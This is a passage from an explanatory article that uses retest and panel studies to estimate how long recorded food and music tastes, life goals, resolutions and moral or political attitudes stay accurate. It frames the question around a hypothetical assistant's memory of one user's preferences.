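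Whatever the reason, an assistant's record of a broad preference, such as "likes spicy food", is more reliable than its record of a specific one, such as "likes mapo tofu".

The retest studies with a known interval show how little the length of the wait explains on its own:

| What people judged | People | Interval | Retest figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness of faces | University students | 1 week | .74 | Earlier study reviewed by Pugach and colleagues |
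| Savoury and sweet foods, as two groups | 139 | About 6 weeks | .75 to .90 | *Development and Validation of the Food Liking Questionnaire in a French-Canadian Population* |
| Geometric shapes | 9 adults | About 5 months | .6 to .7 | Earlier study reviewed by Pugach and colleagues |
| Music genres | 236 adolescents and young adults | Up to 21 months | .41 to .67 | *From death metal to R&B?* |
| Music styles | The same 236 | Up to 21 months | .77 to .86 | *From death metal to R&B?* |

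The highest figures don't come from the shortest intervals. Preferences for music styles were about as stable over 21 months as preferences for groups of foods over six weeks, and more stable than preferences for faces over one week. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since some are based on comparisons between people and others on comparisons of each person's own ratings. But they suggest that most of the disagreement between a person's two answers appears within weeks, and that any later decay is slow enough for differences between measures to hide it.

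### Liking hot food and wanting it tonight

Nadia can like Sichuan food as much as ever and still want soup this evening. Her lasting tastes affect what she tends to choose over many occasions, but what she wants at a given moment also depends on her mood, her company and what she had for lunch. In the French-Canadian study, how much people liked a food correlated only .19 to .39 with how often they ate it. That is far too low for an assistant to infer one from the other. Liking a food and eating it often are different things, so the mismatch would exist even if the record were new.

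Stated liking can also differ from the reaction to an actual dish. *Assessing Food Liking* compared people's questionnaire answers with their ratings after tasting a matching food. Agreement ranged from .22 to .82. Chilli sauce and tom yum, a hot and sour Thai soup, were among the worst, at below .40. Someone may like hot food in general but dislike the particular chilli sauce they taste. When people tasted the same foods twice, their two ratings correlated between .55 and .85, somewhat higher than for the questionnaire. Direct tasting isn't always so consistent. In *Characterizing Individual Differences in Sweet Taste Hedonics*, 21 adults rated sweetened water and vanilla milk in repeated sessions, and their average liking correlated between .64 and .72.

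Single reactions to sound are even noisier. In *Appreciation of singing and speaking voices is highly idiosyncratic*, people rated the same recordings twice. The correlation between a person's two sets of ratings averaged .49 and ranged from −.13 to .78 across individuals, so a person's reaction to a clip is a poor guide to their next reaction to it. Most of what did repeat (between 59% and 75%) reflected personal taste, and the rest reflected taste that people shared.

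Deezer's *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) explains that the music service counts a listen as positive feedback and a skip, usually within the first 30 seconds, as negative. It describes this feedback as noisy, and notes that people repeat songs far more than films or books. That repetition makes the feedback easier to interpret. If Nadia skips a song once after playing it forty times, she may not want it that morning, but if she skips it every time for two months, she has probably gone off it.

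Patterns across many choices can be steady even when individual choices vary. *Protein Valuation in Food Choice Is Positively Associated with Lean Mass* estimated how strongly protein, fat, carbohydrate and energy content predicted each person's choices between foods. For 84 adults tested twice, a week apart, the correlations between the two sets of estimates were .71 for protein, .90 for fat, .97 for carbohydrate and .86 for energy. An assistant could likewise estimate what Nadia's restaurant choices have in common and leave tonight's choice to her. A week is too short to show how long such patterns last.

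### Beyond two years

The longer studies give less direct evidence. In *Wild Years*, Bogt, Hale and Becht (2021) followed 900 Dutch adolescents from age 12 to 21, surveying them yearly five times and once more five years later. They sorted participants into four groups by how their liking for rock, heavy metal and goth music changed. The smallest group, 7% of the sample, liked all three. On the fitted curve, this group's average liking for heavy metal rose from 2.8 out of 5 at age 12 to about 4.5 at 17, then fell to somewhere between 3 and 4 by 21. A record made at 17 would have captured that liking near its peak. A third of the sample liked popular rock to about the same degree throughout. These are group averages, so they don't show how many individuals kept their tastes.

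CultureCase's *The music tastes of each generation are shaped by what genres are* (2025) summarises an analysis of French surveys over four decades, which found that people's tastes were related to the genres prominent when they were young. This fits the common assumption that musical taste settles permanently in youth, but the surveys didn't question the same people each time, so a steady average could hide a good deal of individual switching. For example, half of a generation could like rock at 20 and half at 60 even if many of the original fans had given it up and as many others had taken it up. Nautilus' *Does Musical Taste Narrow with Age?* (2025) reports on research into 450 million song plays. The researchers suggest that listening broadens as people enter adulthood and later narrows, with personal history guiding more of what people explore. If so, an older listener's record might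 stay accurate for longer, though the music within that narrower range could still change from year to year.

Most long studies of food preferences start with small children. *A prospective study of food preferences in childhood* (Nicklaus, Boggio and colleagues, 2004) compared what two- and three-year-olds chose for lunch in a nursery canteen with what 341 of them said about the same foods when they were between 4 and 22. A mismatch could come from the change of method as well as from a change of taste. *Children's Food Preferences* (Carruth, Ziegler and colleagues, 2002) followed 70 children from age two or three to eight, using their mothers' reports. The mothers also rated their own preferences at the start and end, making this one of the few studies to check adults' food tastes after five years or more. With only 70 mothers, a correlation of .7 would have a margin of error of about plus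 or minus .12. Even for children, *Consistency of Food Preferences in Australian Children from 2 to 5 Years* (2018) describes such follow-ups as rare.

There is almost no evidence on whether individual adults keep their tastes for five, ten or twenty years. None of the studies reviewed here gives a retest correlation for adult tastes in food, music, art or film over such a period, so any estimate beyond about two years is an extrapolation.

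The records of recommender systems could help, since they cover many people over long periods. Computer scientists have used them to model changing tastes since at least 2009, when Yehuda Koren's *Collaborative filtering with temporal dynamics* presented an early and influential method for tracking drift in time-stamped ratings. But these records show what people chose from what a service offered them. If a service keeps recommending rock to someone who liked it five years ago, that person will probably keep playing some of it, and the record will make the taste look more stable than it would have been without the recommendations.

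## How long do goals last?

Nadia's wish for financial security and her plan to buy a flat in the city centre are both goals, but they go out of date in different ways. She can care about security a little more or less each year, so researchers study such goals by asking people to rate their importance and correlating ratings made years apart. The plan is different because she either still has it or doesn't. It ends when she buys the flat, gives up on it, or finds a better way to get what she wanted the flat for. The half-life of a plan is therefore a survival time, meaning the time by which half of all such plans have ended, which can't be calculated from a correlation.

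Broad goals have the better data. One panel covers 22 years, far longer than any study of adult tastes.

### Life goals from 18 to 41

Atherton, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Stability and Change in Personality Traits and Major Life Goals From College to Midlife*, followed students who entered the University of California, Berkeley, in 1992. By a major life goal they mean one that shapes a life over years or decades, such as having a high-status career, as opposed to acing an exam. The students rated 23 to 25 of these goals from 1 to 5 in their first week, five more times during college, and again at about 41. Of the 508 who started, 251 took part in the last round. The researchers grouped the goals into seven domains and corrected for random error, so these are latent correlations:

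| Goals | Age 18.6 to 22.6 | Age 22.6 to 40.8 | Age 18.6 to 40.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | .80 | .65 | .63 |
| Family and relationships | .58 | .68 | .58 |
| Aesthetic | .65 | .62 | .57 |
| Political | .50 | .50 | .46 |
| Social (helping others) | .63 | .49 | .44 |
| Hedonistic (fun and excitement) | .55 | .44 | .41 |
| Economic (career, status and wealth) | .67 | .49 | .36 |
| Average | .63 | .55 | .49 |
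| Half-life of the average, plain decay | 6 years | 21 years | 22 years |

Over the whole period, the half-life of the latent correlation ranged from 15 years for economic goals to 33 for religious ones.

Atherton and colleagues think the average half-life is much shorter in the first column because goals change faster in college than afterwards. But a stable share could produce the same pattern, as it did in the invented food panel, even if goals changed no faster at eighteen than at forty.

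Multiplying the two shorter correlations gives a partial test. If all the change accumulated, the correlation over the whole period would be .63 × .55 = .35. It was .49, so faster change in youth can't be the full explanation. Some people who had moved away from their first-week goals later moved back towards them. The exception is economic goals, for which the product is .33 and the actual correlation is .36, so people whose ambitions for money and status had changed by the end of college mostly didn't return to their old ones.

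A stable share of the differences between people can explain the averages fairly well without an effect of age. If 52% of the real differences never fade and the rest have a half-life of just under two years, the three correlations would be .63, .52 and .52. With only 251 people, these are close enough to the actual averages of .63, .55 and .49.

Which explanation is right makes a large difference for someone aged thirty-one. If Nadia's goals fade at the slow rate the students showed after college, the latent correlation after three years is .91, but if they follow the stable-share curve, it is .68.

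Other studies give some support to each. *The stability of vocational interests from early adolescence to middle adulthood* (2005), a meta-analysis, found that the stability of people's interests in types of work stayed flat through much of adolescence and then rose sharply, which suggests that age matters. But *Studying the Motivated Agent Through Time* (2017) found only moderate rank-order consistency in two groups who repeatedly described their own goals, 145 young adults over three years and 163 midlife adults over four. The researchers coded each description for themes such as achievement, finance and travel. Such coding adds noise, so the midlife adults' goals may have been steadier than they looked. The true three-year figure for an adult is probably between .68 and .91. A panel that retested people in their thirties after three to five years could narrow that range.

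Measured goals are less stable than these latent figures suggest. The four-question family scale had a reliability between .56 and .68. If .62 is typical, students' scores correlated at only √.62 = .79 with how much they really cared about family that day. Atherton and colleagues also cite a study of life goals with correlations of .40 to .64 over two years. At a constant rate of decay, those correlations would halve every 1.5 to 3 years. That is hard to reconcile with a correlation of .49 after 22 years, unless much of the early drop is measurement error or change that soon levels off.

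On average, goals in all seven domains also became modestly less important between ages 18 and 41. The declines ranged from 0.08 standard deviations for social goals to 0.40 for political goals. In the fitted trends, hedonistic goals lost importance for every participant, economic goals for 90% and religious goals for 63%. People whose ratings fell sharply in one domain tended to have sharp falls in others, so they weren't replacing old goals with new ones. Atherton and colleagues suggest that people may have reached some goals, run out of time for others, or worked out which ones suited them. An assistant with a twenty-year-old record would therefore tend to overestimate how much its user still wants nearly everything in it.

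Importance also differs from effort, which these ratings don't measure. A person can call ten goals very important, but hours spent on one aren't available for another. An assistant that divides up Nadia's evenings and salary needs to know about effort.

### Profiles, interests and a new child

The Berkeley correlations compare people with one another. Neuroscience News' *From Teen Dreams to Adult Achievements* summarises a 12-year study by Andreea Sutu, Rodica Damian and colleagues that also measured how stable the order of each person's own goals was. The researchers followed two representative samples of Icelandic youth, of 485 and 1,339 people, from adolescence into young adulthood. They found "relatively high" stability both between people (rank-order stability) and within each person's own set of goals (profile stability). Most goals became less important, as at Berkeley, but family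 and community goals did not. The relatively high profile stability is somewhat surprising, because people at this age leave school, start work and often move away from their parents.

Interests in types of work lie between tastes and goals. Schultz, Connolly and colleagues (2017), in *Vocational interests across 20 years of adulthood*, found strong rank-order stability over two decades, with larger changes in people who had experiences such as losing a job. *Stability of vocational interests over 4 year 8 year and 12 year* (1988) found that two interest profiles from the same person were significantly more alike than randomly matched profiles. People who rated their interests as stable also tended to have more stable interests, so a user may have some idea of how far to trust an old record. In a study of over 8,000 adults that Michigan State University describes, interests measured in 2011–2012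 still predicted outcomes in work, relationships and community life more than a decade later.

It is unclear whether having a daughter changed Nadia's life goals. Buchinger, Richter and Heckhausen (2022), in *The development of life goals across the adult life span*, cite a study of the transition to parenthood in which life goals had high rank-order and profile stability over one year, for both new parents and childless people. They consider a year too short, since people may change long before or after a birth. In their own data, from a German panel of 52,052 people who rated nine life goals, having children stayed important to people who already had them and to people too old to have them. People nearly always drop an instrumental goal once they reach it, but they may keep a broad goal such as having children.

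### Resolutions and plans

Data on New Year's resolutions come closest to a survival curve for short-run goals, because the resolutions all start on the same day. *A large-scale experiment on New Year's resolutions* (Oscarsson, Carlbring and colleagues, 2020) cites an older study in which Norcross and Vangarelli followed 200 people. Of these, 77% had kept their resolutions after one week, 55% after one month, 43% after three months, 40% after six months and 19% after two years. The median resolution therefore lasted between one and three months.

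The rate of loss slowed greatly over time. At the first week's rate, people would have abandoned half their resolutions in under three weeks. Losing half of those left at six months would have taken about 17 months at the average rate between then and two years. Resolutions may get stronger with age, or the half-hearted ones may fail first, which would produce the same curve. Either way, an assistant can expect a goal that its user has kept up for six months to last much longer than one from last week.

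Oscarsson and colleagues' own study found that resolutions lasted longer. They recruited 1,066 people in Sweden and counted a resolution as successful if the person reported sticking to it at 70% or more. By that standard, 89% of those who answered were successful in January, 68% in June and 55% in December. Only 69% of participants answered in December, so the true figure could be anywhere from 38%, if everyone who didn't answer had failed, to 69%, if they had all succeeded. The participants had signed up for a study of resolutions, and some received exercises and monthly follow-ups, so they were probably more motivated than most people.

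In the experiment, a group given extra instruction in setting specific goals with deadlines reported less success than a group with lighter support. Oscarsson and colleagues suggest that specific goals make failure easier to notice. Someone who resolved to exercise twice a week knows when they haven't, while almost anything can count as success for someone who resolved to take better care of their health. As with musical styles and favourite artists, how long a goal appears to last depends partly on how broadly it is worded.

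These figures measure whether people kept their resolutions, but people often fail at things they still want. In *Self-Regulatory Goal Motivational Processes in Sustained New Year Resolution Pursuit*, Dickson, Moberly and colleagues (2021) asked participants directly whether they had abandoned their resolution. In three follow-ups over two months, only 9% to 13% of those who answered said they had, although many participants had stopped answering by then. The most common reason was a change in priorities or circumstances, such as expecting a baby. At the start, 24% had made the same resolution in earlier years and another 29% had partly done so. These people had probably failed at least once and still wanted the same thing.

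*You have to let go sometimes*, a review of research on giving up goals, describes "frozen" goals, which people have stopped working on but are still committed to. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted many people's goals in this way. An assistant that deletes goals after six months of inactivity would delete frozen goals as well as abandoned ones.

Asking users to report back doesn't necessarily help. In *Changing Behavioral Lifestyle Risk Factors Related to Cognitive Decline in Later Life*, 1,212 Dutch adults set goals in an online health programme. They reported on 48% of the 2,288 goals they chose from a standard list, and had achieved 39% of the ones they reported on. Nobody running the programme could tell whether people had achieved the other 52%, given up on them or just stopped logging in.

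Plans for work and study can change quickly around the end of school. In *A Smooth Versus Rocky Path From School to Work*, about half of a sample of young Germans entered vocational training for an occupation of lower status than the one they had expected a year before leaving school, though some may still have wanted the original job. *Putting the Goal Back into Grit* grouped Finnish pupils by their persistence and their commitment to academic goals. Pupils in the most committed group had a 62% chance of still being in it a year later and a 34% chance of having moved to a more moderate group.

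*Similarities and Differences in the Trajectories of Young Adults' Major Developmental Goals* (Yau, 2019) gives reason for caution about all such percentages. In their last month of high school, 461 Los Angeles students named up to three goals for the next ten years, and they did so again four years later.

| Type of goal | Named it again, among those who named it at first | Named it later, among those who didn't at first |
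|---|---|---|
| Education | 70% | 48% |
| Career | 70% | 58% |
| Relationships | 60% | 47% |
| Financial | 50% | 47% |

Half of the students who named a financial goal still had one four years later, but students who hadn't named one at first were almost as likely to name one later. The first answer was therefore nearly useless for predicting the later one, and the 50% figure should not be read as a four-year half-life. The first answer was more informative for education goals, where the gap between the two groups was 22 percentage points. The limit of three goals lowers all the percentages in the first column, since a student could still want something that no longer made the list. Finishing a degree also removes a goal. The broad categories raise the percentages, since someone who wanted a car at 18 and to pay off a loan at 22 would count as having kept a financial goal.

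### The flat and what it was for

In a hypothetical group of a thousand people in Nadia's position at thirty-one, everyone wants financial security and is saving for a particular flat to get it. Each year, 2% stop caring much about security. Also each year, for 25% of those who still want both security and the flat, a change such as a job elsewhere, a child or a fall in rents makes the flat a poor way to get security. Both rates are invented, and for simplicity nobody buys the flat.

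Of 1,000 people who want security and a flat, 941 (.98³ = 94%) still want security after three years, and 397 (.98³ × .75³ = 40%) still want the flat. The wish for security has a median survival time of 34 years and the plan for the flat 2.3 years, though the same person stated both in the same conversation. The result for the plan depends heavily on the 25% annual rate at which people drop it. At 10% a year, 686 people would still want the flat after three years and the median would be 5.5 years.

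At the higher rate, an assistant whose record contains only "saving for a flat" is wrong about 603 people. If the record also gives the reason, the assistant is still right about what 544 of them were trying to achieve, and can suggest something else that serves the same purpose. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* describes people doing this themselves when a goal becomes unattainable, by finding a new path to it or choosing a new goal that serves the same higher one. Nadia might look for a cheaper house near her new job, or put the money into a pension.

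Continuing to pay into the flat fund could do harm beyond putting some savings in the wrong place. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (2025) found that people who let go of goals they were struggling with tended to report less stress (a correlation of −.25) and less anxiety (−.21), though they also made less progress (−.15). These correlations don't show that letting go caused the relief, but a monthly transfer towards a flat she no longer wants is at least an unhelpful reminder of the old goal.

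The assistant also needs to have recorded the right reason. Buchinger and colleagues' panel includes owning a home as a life goal, alongside having children and being there for others, and some people want to own a home for its own sake. Nadia's new job rules out the flat in the centre, but if she is one of those people, a pension would be a poor substitute for owning a home. The voice interviewer could have found this out three years earlier by asking whether she would still want to buy if renting were just as safe.

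## How long do attitudes and moral judgements last?

People often contradict their own moral judgements within days, but most of these changes are temporary. Lasting changes in moral and political attitudes are fairly small over several years. A single answer can therefore be a poor record of someone's attitude on the day they give it, and only slightly worse a few years later.

### Two weeks of kidney decisions

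Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including their number of children, their past drinking, any violent crimes, and how many years of life a transplant would add. The results cover 404 people who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. The same six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise.

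On average, people departed from their own usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the easiest pairs, where seven features favoured one patient and one feature favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had found much the same in two smaller studies. They analysed responses from 19 people in one and 52 in the other, over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three pairs that divided the sample. Only 5 of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

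Both studies count how often a person departed from the patient they chose more often, which understates how often two of that person's answers would conflict. If someone chooses the same patient 86% of the time, two of their answers will conflict 2 × .86 × .14 = 24% of the time. The average across participants is lower because many never changed their answer. Based on the spread Boerstler and colleagues report, two answers to one of their divisive pairs would conflict about 17% to 20% of the time.

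Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, because on the divisive pairs people took longer over their unusual answers than over their usual ones. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated how much weight each person gave to each feature, and found that people were less consistent when their own weights made the two patients nearly equal. An assistant could use such estimates to predict which answers to distrust. But answers to these close calls, though less reliable, also tend to reveal the most about where a person draws the line.

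Some people's answers also became harder to predict as time passed. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers from one session and tested it on later ones. They split the sample in half by how consistent people's answers were, and again by how similar the models fitted to each person's separate sessions were. The 153 people in the less consistent half both times had error rates 16 percentage points higher than the 147 in the more consistent half both times. Some of this gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict random answers. But if random answering were the only cause, the error rate would stay constant. For these 153 people, the error rate rose with the number of questions since training, clearly for three of the four sessions used.

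Participants may have paid less attention in later sessions, so that rise doesn't prove that their moral views changed. Many of the more consistent participants came to rely on fewer features, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone can't show which.

In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, two models of the same person, each fitted to a different session, made the same prediction for 80% of possible pairs of patients. The researchers also simulated participants who always followed a fixed rule, and even their session models agreed on only 89% of pairs, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency comes from fitting a model to so few answers. Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, but that figure isn't directly comparable with the 80%, because those models used all of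 each person's sessions and were therefore less noisy.

The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Doctors or kidney patients might answer more consistently, or at least be inconsistent about different cases than these participants were.

### Answers without opinions

Some answers may not express a preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues, people's answers at different times were only weakly correlated. He concluded that many people had no real opinion and had answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

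Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the same problem affects reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training AI models on people's judgements of their outputs. They distinguish non-attitudes from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Someone who prefers answer A to answer B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, which a model can reasonably learn. But someone who has to rate a routine greeting probably has no preference to learn, though their rating looks the same in the dataset as one that reflects a preference.

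In two datasets of such judgements, Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency was common and skewed ratings in a particular direction. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also reverse some close majorities, so inconsistency probably accounts for less than the full 18.6%. The inconsistent raters may also have held real views that differed from the others', in which case removing them would discard those views along with the noise.

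Consistent answers can mislead too. One rater may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass a retest, but treating their ratings as answers to the same question would misrepresent at least one of them.

If a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, they may have changed their mind, had a passing thought, or had no opinion either time. Asking a third time can help separate lasting changes from the rest.

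### Does a changed answer last?

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compare two models of how people answer the same question over the years. Let $y_{it}$ be person $i$'s answer in wave $t$ of a survey, and let $v_{it}$ be whatever is new on that occasion. In the active updating model, people start from their previous answer:

$$y_{it} = y_{i,t-1} + v_{it}$$

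Anything that moves the answer becomes part of the starting point for the next one, so changes last until something else happens. In the settled dispositions model, each person has a fixed baseline $U_i$, and their answers scatter around it:

$$y_{it} = U_i + v_{it}$$

A news story or a bad week can move one answer, but it has no effect on the next.

The two models make different predictions about a third wave. If changes last, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does, because it includes everything that has happened since. If people scatter around a fixed baseline, the first two answers are equally good clues to it, and their average is the best prediction. Kiley and Vaisey test this with

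$$E(y_{i3}) = \alpha + \phi\beta\, y_{i2} + (1-\phi)\beta\, y_{i1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a constant, $\beta$ measures how well the two earlier answers together predict the third, and $\phi$ is the more recent answer's share of the weight. $\phi$ is .5 if people have settled dispositions and moves towards 1 if they actively update their views. Heise's formula for reliability, by contrast, depends on the assumption that real change accumulates.

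Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions in the General Social Survey, which interviewed three groups of US adults three times each over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change for 75 of the questions, about 40%. Most values of $\phi$ were between .5 and .6.

Of 2,259 people asked whether a woman pregnant as a result of rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 changed their answer between the first and second waves of the survey. In the third wave, 147 of them gave the new answer again and 110 went back to the old one. If nobody had really changed their view, about half of the 257, or 129, would have given the new answer again by chance. Kiley and Vaisey therefore conclude that about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, show evidence of lasting change.

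That count is probably about half the true number, because anyone who changed for good should be left out of the 257 before the rest are split evenly between the two answers. If 110 people went back, about 110 others should have kept the new answer by chance. That leaves 37 of the 147 who kept it, or 1.6% of the sample, who changed for good. Kiley and Vaisey estimate lasting change at under 1% of people for most questions and no more than 5% for any. Doubling those estimates for the same reason gives under 2% and no more than 10%, so lasting change is still rare on most questions.

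In a second analysis, Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, compared how well versions of the two models fitted all three answers, instead of only predicting the third. They counted each question in each group as a separate case, for a total of 536. The settled model fitted better in 71% of cases and the updating model in 16%, while the rest were inconclusive. Among the questions put to all three groups, the settled model fitted better in every group for 69 questions. The updating model did so for only three: how often people read a newspaper, how often they go to a bar, and whether they have a gun at home. The gun question is a useful check on the method, since a gun normally stays in the house until someone gets rid of it.

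"Settled" here means only that changes in people's answers tend not to last. Answers can vary a great deal around a settled baseline.

Nor does a $\phi$ near .5 show that an attitude will last for decades. Kiley and Vaisey warn that random error pulls $\phi$ towards .5, and an invented example shows how strongly. Suppose that a question has a reliability of .60 and that every real change of attitude lasts. The latent correlation is .90 after two years and .81 after four, so the observed correlations are .54 and .486. If answers are equally spread out in every wave, then

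$$\phi = \frac{r_{23} - r_{12}r_{13}}{(r_{23} - r_{12}r_{13}) + (r_{13} - r_{12}r_{23})} = \frac{.278}{.278 + .194} = .59$$

All the real change in this example is updating, yet a value of .59 looks like weak evidence of it. The latent correlation halves every 13 years and falls below .8 after just over four years. Four years of data are enough to rule out rapid, lasting change on most of these questions, but not slow change that would matter to an assistant relying on a ten-year-old record.

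### Which attitudes move

In Vaisey and Kiley's analysis, the settled model was favoured most often for trust in other people (91% of cases), gender roles (89%) and civil liberties (86%). Lasting change was most common in behaviour. The updating model was favoured in 50% of cases about religious activities, such as going to church, and 41% of cases about social life. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that other people help to maintain these changes. For example, someone who starts going to church makes friends there who then expect to see them.

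Party loyalty and political outlook also behave differently, perhaps for a similar reason. People reported their party identification very consistently, but when they did switch, the change tended to last. Whether they called themselves liberal or conservative varied more from one wave to the next, but showed no sign of lasting change among people over thirty. Evans and Neundorf, in *Core Political Values and the Long-Term Shaping of Partisanship*, found a similar contrast in a British panel from 1991 to 2007, where views on equality, free enterprise and the role of government were more stable than party loyalty. An assistant that records only a user's party may therefore need to update its record even if the user's underlying views haven't changed.

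Public opinion can shift a lot without individuals changing their minds. US opinion on gay marriage and legal marijuana moved considerably in these years. Kiley and Vaisey found clear evidence of lasting individual change on gay marriage, but only weak evidence on marijuana, where most of the shift came from younger people replacing older ones. An assistant that updated its record of a user's views to follow the polls would have been right more often about gay marriage than about marijuana.

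Some records become stale because the thing they refer to changes. The survey asks how much confidence people have in the leaders of the executive branch of the federal government, which in practice means the president's administration. Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush between the 2008 and 2010 waves, so the three groups experienced the change at different points:

| Waves | When the president changed | How well the first two answers predict the third ($\beta$) | Share of weight on the second answer ($\phi$) |
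|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, 2008, 2010 | Between the second and third | .10 | Not reported |
| 2008, 2010, 2012 | Between the first and second | .51 | .95 |
| 2010, 2012, 2014 | No change | .65 | .57 |

Two answers about confidence in Bush's administration were almost no use for predicting a person's confidence in Obama's. When the first answer was about Bush and the second about Obama, only the second was much use for predicting the third. When the president was the same throughout, the answers followed much the same pattern as those about an ordinary settled attitude. No half-life describes this well, because the record would have been fairly useful until the president changed and nearly useless the next day. An assistant could avoid the problem by storing which administration the user was talking about.

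A low $\beta$ without any change of referent is a different problem. People's answers about racial stereotypes, for example, were so inconsistent from one survey wave to the next that Kiley and Vaisey doubt the value of asking repeatedly. Answers about particular areas of public spending were also fairly inconsistent. A snapshot of answers like these is unreliable from the start, and renewing it would mostly replace one noisy answer with another.

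### How much people change over longer periods

Four years may be too short to see much lasting change. Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six longer panels from five countries, with 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar characteristics. He tested a model in which each person's answers scatter around a straight line that can slope up or down over the years. This model fitted best for 297 of the measures. The settled model, which gives each person a fixed baseline, fitted best for 112, the step-by-step updating model fitted best for none, and 19 were inconclusive. Lersch concludes that people keep changing in lasting ways through adult life, but that these changes are small compared with the stable differences between people, and that answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year.

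Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues argue in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* that this result, which seems to contradict Kiley and Vaisey, is quite close to theirs. Both sides found small but lasting change on most questions. In Lersch's data, people moved by an average of only about .07 standard deviations in ten years, though this average could hide larger individual changes if some people moved up while others moved down. The disagreement arose largely because both sides had sorted questions by whether people changed, when it was more useful to ask how much they changed.

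Edelmann and colleagues measure this for 609 questions from seven surveys in the same five countries, including the General Social Survey. Like Lersch, they fit a line to each person's answers. They then calculate $V(D)$, the share of all variance that people's positions at the midpoint of their lines explain, and $V(C)$, the extra share that the slopes explain. Their measure is

$$\omega = \frac{V(C)}{V(C) + V(D)}$$

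The share of systematic variance that comes from people changing had a median of .094 and a maximum of .26. Stable differences between people typically made up 55% to 70% of all variance, lasting change 3% to 8%, and fluctuation or error 22% to 37%.

Questions about life satisfaction, personal finances and particular leaders or parties had some of the highest values of $\omega$, while those about religious identity, gender roles and civil liberties had very low ones. Even related questions could differ considerably. Change accounted for 16% of the systematic variance in Americans' confidence in the press but only 5% in their confidence in religious leaders. Edelmann and colleagues also found more change in party loyalty and in liberal or conservative outlook than in most other political attitudes they compared, which makes the earlier result that this outlook is settled after thirty less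 certain.

A median of about 9% sounds negligible, but it understates how much a snapshot can lose. $\omega$ reflects how far people stray from the middle of their own lines, while an assistant compares a record from one end with the person at the other. In the General Social Survey, the median $\omega$ was .069, from three waves over four years. With three equally spaced waves, the variance due to change at either end is 1.5 times the average, or .104. If people's slopes are unrelated to their midpoints, the correlation between their true positions at the start and at the end is

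$$\frac{.931 - .104}{.931 + .104} = .80$$

This is probably too low, because Edelmann and colleagues fitted the lines to the same answers they were trying to explain, so some of the slopes will reflect random variation. If $\omega$ were half as large, the correlation would be .90. A latent correlation between .80 and .90 after four years is a reasonable rough estimate for a typical question in this survey, though some questions will be well outside that range.

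*Incremental Predictive Gain from Change* (2026) avoids the fitting problem by testing predictions on answers the model hasn't seen. For several attitude questions in a long-running British panel, allowing for systematic change did little to improve these predictions. This is reassuring for anyone relying on old records, but it could also mean that attitudes changed in ways the model couldn't predict.

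These averages, like the half-life in the invented food panel, could reflect a small change in many people or a large change in a few. Keskintürk, Bello and Vaisey point out this limitation in *The promises and pitfalls of using panel data* (2025).

### One answer or several

Because fluctuation is so much larger than lasting change, an assistant can often improve its record of an attitude more by asking several times at the start than by using a newer answer. One General Social Survey question analysed by Edelmann and colleagues asks whether government should do more to solve problems or leave them to private businesses. Fluctuation and error account for 37% of the variance, and lasting change for less than 1% of the rest, so two answers should correlate at about .6 whether they are two years apart or four. The abortion question looks steadier, since 89% of people gave the same answer two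 years later, but agreement is high partly because the question has only two possible answers.

In the invented example with a reliability of .60, a single answer correlates at √.60 = .77 with the person's true attitude that day. The average of three answers has a reliability of

$$\frac{3 \times .60}{1 + 2 \times .60} = .82$$

and so correlates at √.82 = .90 with the true attitude. After two years, when the latent correlation has fallen to .90, the old average still correlates at .81 with the current attitude. It is therefore a better guide than a single new answer, and it stays at least as good for about three years. For a fully settled attitude, it would stay better indefinitely.

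These figures assume that the errors in the three answers are independent. Errors in answers from a single conversation wouldn't be, because the same mood or news story could affect all three. Asking on different days would help, and so would varying the wording.

For choices between two options, the gain from asking repeatedly depends on how strongly the person favours one option. Suppose someone would choose the first kidney patient 80% of the time. One answer has an 80% chance of matching their usual choice, the majority of three answers has a 90% chance, and the majority of five has a 94% chance. But if they would choose the first patient only 52% of the time, even dozens of answers would barely reveal a preference. The record should then show that they are nearly indifferent, so that the assistant knows to leave such decisions to someone else or to a rule that people have agreed on.

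Combining new answers with old ones is better than replacing the old ones. For a settled attitude, the two should get equal weight. In the invented example, where $\phi$ is .59, the newer answer should get 59% of the weight and the two-year-old answer 41%. This weighted average correlates at .84 with the person's current attitude, compared with .77 if an assistant keeps only the newer answer.

If Nadia tells her assistant three years later that the new runway might be a good idea, the assistant should take this as a sign that her opposition is weaker than it had recorded, and perhaps ask her again another day. But if the airport has since agreed to ban night flights, her first answer was about a different plan, and the assistant should give that answer much less weight.

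## How long do basic values last?

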